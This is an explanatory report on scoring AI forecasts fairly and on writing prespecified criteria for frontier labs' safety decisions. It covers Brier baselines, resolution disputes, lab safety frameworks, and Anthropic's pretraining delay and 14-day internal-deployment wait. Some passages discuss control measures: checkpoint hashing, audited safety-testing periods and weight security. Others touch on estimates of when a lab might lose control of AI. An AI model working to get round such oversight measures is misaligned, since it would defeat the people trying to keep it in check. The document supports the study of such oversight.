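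The independent tracker's 51% is the share of its 53 predictions that were confirmed (14), ahead of schedule (three) or on track (ten). Of the rest, four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine weren't yet testable. Counting only the confirmed predictions gives 26%. Leaving out the last two groups gives 27 out of 31, or 87%. The person who runs the tracker approves each verdict by hand and publishes the evidence for and against it, so readers can do their own count. He also noticed that predictions about security and misuse tended to come true earlier than predictions about capabilities, which an overall percentage doesn't show.

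The newest grading is the most favourable and the hardest to check. Lifland and colleagues based it on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the story doesn't reach until five months later. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a grader should record this result as provisional.

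It also counts against a forecast the same people made in August, when even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If METR is right, the forecasters' April 2025 story did better than the model they built with 16 more months of evidence.

### Why a story is hard to score

A story describes only one of the possible futures that a forecast should cover. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore thought AI would probably progress more slowly than in the story, so a figure below 100% is roughly what they should have expected.

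Writing the story one period at a time, with each period following from the one before, may have widened this gap. Steps tend to run late by more than they run early, so a step's most likely length is often shorter than its average length. If each of four steps most likely takes three months but takes five on average, a story that uses the most likely lengths lasts 12 months, while the real events take 20 on average. Events would then move at 60% of the story's pace, even if the writers understood every step perfectly.

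The details of a scenario cause a different problem, because critics can always pick out a false one and admirers a striking true one. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that AI develops in the story, because anything so specific is unlikely. Even if each of ten details has a 70% chance of being right given the others, there is less than a 3% chance that all ten are right.

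The best solution is for forecasters to give each checkable claim its own probability. Their score then drops moderately when a 70% claim fails, and a 15% claim that comes true isn't treated as proof of exceptional skill. The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities for its main forecasts but revises them often. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Frequent revision is good forecasting, but if such an AI arrives in 2027, admirers will quote the story and critics will quote the 2029 date. A fair grader would score every version for the period when it was current.

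### Two other sets of grading rules

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the next edition scores them. Each prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline. The wording never changes after publication, and the report gives a reason for every verdict. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it scored 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if partial hits count as half.

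This complete record is much more useful than a list of successes. The introduction to *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) mentions three past predictions, all of which came true.

The first of the rules' two weaknesses is partial hits, which the authors tell readers to treat with suspicion. They marked two of the ten predictions from 2025 as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses, so that year's score is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether a partial hit counts as zero, half or one. In earlier years, only eight of 59 predictions were partial hits.

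The other weakness is the lack of probabilities. A 48% success rate would be excellent for events with a 20% chance and poor for events with an 80% chance. The authors say that most of their predictions were about unlikely events, which is plausible, but they didn't record how unlikely each one was. They also compare their scores by subject, 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics, but that difference could easily be chance because they made ten predictions about industry and only four about geopolitics.

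*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes claims with much later deadlines. Two years later, an independent grader marked three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. He also wrote down what would change his verdicts. For example, he rejected the prediction that open models would fade, because they were only three to six months behind the best private ones, but he would reopen it if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

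Writing down such conditions makes it harder for a grader to protect an old verdict. But the grader chose them two years into the forecast, when he already knew how much of it had turned out, and Aschenbrenner never agreed to them. The grader also had to decide what the prediction meant, and he chose what a careful reader would have understood in 2024. That rule is fair, but one reader still objected that open models were far enough behind that the prediction hadn't clearly missed.

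The State of AI Report's rules are better for predictions that fall due within a year, because a fixed deadline leaves less room for excuses. The report found that many of its misses were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In 2018, it predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, and this took until about 2022. The report still counts this as a miss, rightly, because anyone can predict a likely event without a deadline. For forecasts that run for a decade, the second scorecard's provisional verdicts are more useful, as long as nobody counts "on track" as a success. AI Forecast Ledger avoids this by leaving open forecasts out of its count.

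### Simple baselines

A forecaster's score needs to be compared with a baseline. Two useful baselines are predicting that nothing will change and predicting that the recent trend will continue. Participants in the 2022 tournament mostly failed to beat either. To make the comparison, a grader can divide the forecaster's average Brier score by the baseline's and subtract the result from 1. A positive number means the forecaster did better than the baseline.

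Suppose the baseline gives each of 20 AI milestones a 10% chance and a forecaster gives each one 25%. If five of them happen, the baseline scores 0.21 and the forecaster 0.1875, which is 11% better. If only two happen, the scores are 0.09 and 0.1125, and the forecaster is 25% worse.

The choice of baseline matters a lot when scoring AI forecasts. Todd's early forecasts, for example, often fell between the old trend and the new, faster one. Someone who beat the old trend but not the new one has shown only that they noticed the acceleration. Graders should calculate both baselines on the day of the forecast, because anyone who waits can choose the trend that favors a particular forecaster.

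The crowd's forecast is a harder baseline to beat. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how far an AI forecaster improves on the human crowd, since the AI could get a good score by copying a prediction market. Human forecasters can do the same. If a commentator gives a 30% probability when the market is already at 30%, a good score reflects the market's accuracy and doesn't show that the commentator improved on it.

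It isn't enough for a forecaster to be well calibrated either, meaning that about a tenth of the events they give a 10% chance happen. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals meet to elect a pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about them. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated on this one election but much more useful.

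### Who decides whether it happened

A proper scoring rule can't correct for questions that were settled wrongly. Paleka and colleagues report that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and that one automated system made errors on 1% to 5% of questions. If graders sometimes make mistakes, forecasters who are nearly certain can improve their logarithmic scores by moving their forecasts away from 0% or 100%, so the rule no longer rewards them for reporting exactly what they believe.

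With few questions, one doubtful verdict can change a forecaster's score a lot. Ajeya Cotra gave five tasks an 80% chance each for 2026 and five harder ones a 20% chance each. If those probabilities are right, her expected average Brier score is 0.16. One of the 20% tasks is for AI to write a publishable maths paper, and the verdict on that task alone changes her average by 0.06, more than a third of the expected score.

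Cotra, Todd, the AI Futures Project and the State of AI Report all graded their own forecasts. They published enough detail for others to disagree with them, but it would be better to have outsiders do the grading. Two people would grade each forecast separately, without knowing who made it, and a third would settle any disagreements. The graders should also publish how often the first two disagreed. If they disagreed on a fifth of the questions, readers should ignore small differences between forecasters' scores. Outsiders can have interests too. The grader of *Situational Awareness* disclosed that he wanted people to visit his website. He also disclosed that an AI model had gathered much of the evidence.

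### Scoring the reasoning separately

Two people can give low probabilities for different reasons, and their scores on the final question won't show the difference. Dan Mayland gave a low probability for a Millennium problem because of the Clay Institute's two-year rule, while Todd gave a low probability because he doubted what AI could do.

The simplest remedy is to ask for the parts of a forecast as well as the total. In an invented version of this case, Ben gives a 50% chance that AI will produce a proof by the end of 2027, and a 2% chance that the institute will recognise it by then if it does. Clara gives a 2% chance of a proof and a 50% chance of recognition. Both totals are 1%, so Ben and Clara will score the same on the final question. But when the proof appears in November 2026, Ben's Brier score for that part is 0.25 and Clara's is 0.96, where lower is better. If the institute then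 follows its rule and doesn't recognise the proof by the end of 2027, Ben will also score much better on recognition.

This works for long forecasts too, if the forecaster names steps that should come first. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that it would have been better with a more precise definition and earlier milestones. It then offers a version that could be proved wrong and describes what would have to happen beforehand for that version to come true. A grader can use such milestones to begin checking the company's reasoning before the final date, though a missed milestone may be one that the critic chose and the company never accepted.

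When a forecaster's reasoning doesn't divide neatly into probabilities, a grader can read it with the final number and the outcome removed. The grader can check whether the forecaster started from how often similar events have happened, read the resolution criteria (the rule for marking the forecast true or false), gave the best reason to expect a different result, and said what would change their mind. Two graders should do this separately.

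The marks for reasoning should stay separate from the Brier score, because a good writer can make a poor forecast sound convincing. Graders can also test whether forecasters with high marks for reasoning in 2026 make more accurate forecasts in 2027, across subjects that don't all depend on the same burst of progress. If they don't, the marks are probably measuring how well people write.

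## What can be written down in advance to judge AI safety strategies fairly?

Before a lab acts, it can write down its options, its estimates and the results it expects, and give a copy to someone outside the lab. Observers can then judge its strategy by a prespecified criterion, a test written down before anyone knew the result. Labs already publish rules that partly serve this purpose, but outsiders often can't check whether a lab followed them, and labs sometimes change the rules before anyone can apply them.

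### What a decision record should contain

The hypothetical lab that estimated a 10% chance of a serious cyberattack could have filed the record below on the day it released its model. The first three rows use the same units of benefit and harm as before and add one new option.

| Entry | What the lab writes |
|---|---|
| Options | Release the model to everyone, release it to selected partners, or keep it private. |
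| Probabilities | The chance of a serious attack within six months is 10% with a full release, 2% with partners only and zero if the model stays private. |
| Stakes | The benefits are 10, 5 and 0 units. An attack would cost 50. |
| Reasons | In tests, the model found software flaws but seldom turned them into working attacks. |
| Expected signs | If the estimate is right, monitoring should catch fewer than five serious attempts at misuse a month. |
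| What would change the decision | Restrict the model to partners if the estimated risk rises above 12%. |

Full release is worth 10 − 0.10 × 50 = 5 units, and a partners-only release is worth 5 − 0.02 × 50 = 4. Full release is therefore the best option only while the chance of an attack stays below 12%. That threshold was 20% when the only alternative was to keep the model private. A critic who puts the risk at 15% would approve of the release if the record left out the partners-only option, but condemn it if the record included that option. Labs should therefore list the options they rejected.

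The expected signs matter because six months without incident would provide little evidence about whether the 10% estimate was right, but 40 attempts at misuse in the first month would be clear evidence that it was too low.

Labs have good reasons to keep some of these records secret. If a lab publishes a record's hash when it writes the record, it can still prove later that it didn't edit the text. A hash is a short string computed from the text, and changing even one word changes the hash. But a lab could file one record predicting trouble and another predicting none, then reveal whichever looks better. An auditor who holds all the records can prevent this.

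### What science has learned from preregistration

Scientists who have seen their data face the same problem, because they can choose the analysis that gives the most impressive result, often without noticing. To guard against this, researchers can preregister a study by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect or examine the data. In a Registered Report, reviewers also assess the question and method beforehand, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

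*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, which follow these rules. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may exist because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

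*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only two of 25 did. Other things also changed over those decades, such as the quality of the standard treatment given to comparison groups.

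Strict plans don't seem to make research worse. For *Initial Evidence of Research Quality of Registered Reports Compared with the Standard Publishing Model*, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate Registered Reports and standard papers. The researchers rated Registered Reports clearly higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

Someone also needs to compare the filed plan with what happened. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal. Only two followed their plans exactly, and nine disclosed none of their departures.

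A lab that publishes its own safety criteria is doing something like preregistration. In the equivalent of a Registered Report, independent evaluators would approve the criteria before a release and commit to publishing their verdict, even if it embarrassed the lab. The evidence from science favours this stricter version, but it can't show how well either approach would work for a company that makes a few decisions a year under commercial pressure.

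### Lab safety frameworks as criteria

The major labs' safety frameworks are the closest thing they have to criteria set in advance. A complete rule includes a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, and a required response.

| Framework | Threshold | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Capability tests, reviewed by an internal safety group | Adequate safeguards before release at "High", and during development too at "Critical" |
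| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3 (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level | A review of the case that the risk is acceptable before release |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3 (February 2026) | Dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons | Regular risk reports, partly public | Safeguards and a published safety plan, with less reliance on automatic stopping rules than in earlier versions |

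Outsiders can check whether a lab published a report, and hired testers can check whether a safeguard blocks dangerous requests. Checking whether a model reached a threshold is much harder, because the thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and the lab's staff interpret the tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. That was cautious, but it left outsiders unable to tell whether the model had reached the threshold.

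Late publication is also a problem. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro public in late March 2025, but outsiders had little to check until the company published the first model card, a summary of the model's tests, about three weeks later.

A lab can also follow its own rule and still decide badly. Releasing Claude Mythos Preview to everyone would have complied with Anthropic's policy but would probably have been a mistake. A lab could also delay a harmless model for months because an outdated rule required it. Reviewers should judge separately whether the lab followed its rule, whether the rule was sensible when the lab wrote it, and whether following it was wise given what the lab knew by then.

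### When a lab changes its criteria

OpenAI's earlier framework also rated models for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour, but the April 2025 version dropped the category. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour, and reserve the framework for risks of severe harm that met certain conditions. A forecasting question about OpenAI's persuasion rating then had no possible answer, so people who had answered it carefully got neither credit nor blame.

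The question's writers could have prevented this by naming a substitute in the resolution criteria. For example, the criteria could have said that if OpenAI stopped publishing the rating, three named experts would apply the old definition to its most capable model. Labs could help by reporting results under both the old and new standards for a year after any change.

A lab can change a standard without cheating. Observers can check when it made the change, whether its reason would have been as good if the results had gone the other way, and whether it also reported the result under the old standard. By these tests, OpenAI's persuasion change looks like a real policy decision that it handled badly. Its published persuasion ratings had reached only "medium", so it wasn't avoiding a failed test, but it didn't keep using the old scale. Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later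 by adding harmful manipulation to its framework, so OpenAI's reasons didn't persuade everyone.

Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 is harder to defend. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard, the company narrowed it to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The old standard may have been stricter than any company could meet. But if so, Anthropic had the same reason to change it months earlier. A dated internal record would be the best evidence that it had already been planning the change.

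A rule can state in advance some of the conditions under which it may change. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. This is fairer than a surprise revision because readers knew about the exception beforehand, although OpenAI would still decide for itself whether the exception applied.

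### A live case: Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes two measures whose results nobody yet knows. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also planned to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable.

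The two measures have different aims. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was primarily to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The wait is meant as a small step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. Both belong to a broader plan that Amodei had described in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), to slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He also hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices.

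Critics quickly estimated how much time the measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's figures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation that assumed six more generations of models before Anthropic lost control and no progress during each wait.

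| Measure | Estimated effect | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
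| 14-day wait, six times | 84 days gained | Häggström |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The delay gains so little time in his model because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Gould and Bostock similarly attribute the modest effect of the waits to researchers being able to keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both depend on the same model, so neither independently supports the other.

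These numbers are strong evidence against the claim that the six-week delay is a serious slowdown. But the delay's main stated purpose was better security and alignment, so the numbers don't show that it was pointless. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a security gap that could have let spies steal the model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. If security and alignment don't improve, the delay may have gained only two or three days.

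Other objections concern trust. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could distinguish the delay from a normal training cycle, in which Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and related projects, which is one sign of a real sacrifice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) had already questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, particularly when Anthropic was winning the race.

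Häggström and Lifland object to the choice of options. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction, but he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He therefore wants AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Even perfect compliance with a 14-day wait couldn't settle this disagreement, so a decision record should include stopping as an option and explain why Anthropic rejected it.

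### Draft criteria for both measures

Anthropic's wording leaves several gaps. The company hasn't published the original start date, and "from November to January" could mean less than five weeks or as many as 13. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But it hasn't published a standard, so nobody else can tell whether it should be satisfied. The 14 days begin after training, so the commitment doesn't clearly cover researchers' use of a nearly finished version before training ends.

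*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), from earlier in November, proposes a scheme that would close the last gap. A lab would file a hash of each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with an auditor, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The rules would apply as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and a lab that wrongly treated a model as exempt would face a penalty.

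The criteria below are partly based on that scheme. The thresholds are invented, and Anthropic hasn't agreed to any of them, but evaluators could agree on similar ones before training starts in January. Amodei says embedded evaluators have begun working with Anthropic, so they may be able to see the necessary logs.

| Question | Training delay | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic keep its promise? | Computing logs show no pretraining run above an agreed size for at least 42 days after the original start date. | Usage logs show that nobody used any covered checkpoint for capabilities research until 14 days after its hash was filed. |
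| Did it use the time well? | Outside testers try to steal the weights in December and again before training starts. By the second attempt, Anthropic has fixed at least 80% of the serious weaknesses they found. Alignment tests chosen in December also show improvement. | Safety testers have full access from the first day and report before the wait ends. |
| Was the time long enough? | Evaluators confirm that Anthropic has met a written standard before training starts. Otherwise the delay continues. | Of the serious problems found in a model's first 90 days, at least three-quarters came to light in the first 14. |
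| Did it cost any speed? | At least 100 of the reassigned staff are still doing safety work at the end of March. | Researchers complete comparable capabilities projects more slowly during the wait than after it. |
| What should reviewers ignore? | A quiet spring, a rival's launch and Anthropic's share price | The mere fact that a model caused no harm |

Share prices belong in the last row because they don't measure whether the weights are now harder to steal. ABC News reports that Anthropic's rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which people could cite as proof either of a publicity stunt or that safety is profitable.

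Reviewers should also record how much each result would change their minds. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the delay is a serious safety effort and not a normal pause between training runs. The observer expects Anthropic to pass the test on fixing weaknesses 80% of the time if the effort is serious and 30% of the time if it isn't. A pass should raise the 50% estimate to about 73%, and a failure should lower it to about 22%. A quiet spring is almost equally likely either way, so it should hardly change the estimate.

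For the 14-day wait, the most useful criterion is probably the comparison with problems found later. If testers keep finding serious problems in the fifth and sixth weeks, Anthropic will have good evidence that the wait should be longer, perhaps the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation. The company should also set a point for judging the experiment, such as after the third model, because otherwise it could always put off concluding that the experiment had failed.

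### Gaming, frozen mistakes and surprises

Labs can game any published criterion. Anthropic could describe capabilities research as safety research during the 14 days, or fix many easy weaknesses and leave the hardest. Rules can also create bad incentives by accident. annawang decided against making each wait block further training, partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Gaming is a good reason to let outsiders choose some tests without telling the lab which ones, and to read the logs as well as the totals. It is a weaker reason to have no criteria, since a lab with none can pick a flattering standard afterwards.

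A standard set in December may also turn out to measure the wrong kind of security, and a lab that cares about its record might keep working towards it anyway. But a prespecified criterion only has to bind the reviewers. The lab can depart from its plan if it records the reason before it knows the result, and reviewers can then report how it did under both the old and new plans. Science allows such departures too. The problem in the preregistered psychology studies was that so many of them went undisclosed.

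A record written in advance can't list every event, but it can include a procedure for those it omits. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, a reviewer could easily have written careful criteria about jailbreaks and omitted the government order that shut the model down three days later. annawang's scheme lets an auditor approve the early use of one named checkpoint in an emergency, for instance to stop a harmful model that is already causing damage. A higher authority must then confirm or revoke the approval. Reviewers could similarly judge unlisted events separately, asking someone who hasn't heard the outcome whether a competent lab would have listed them.
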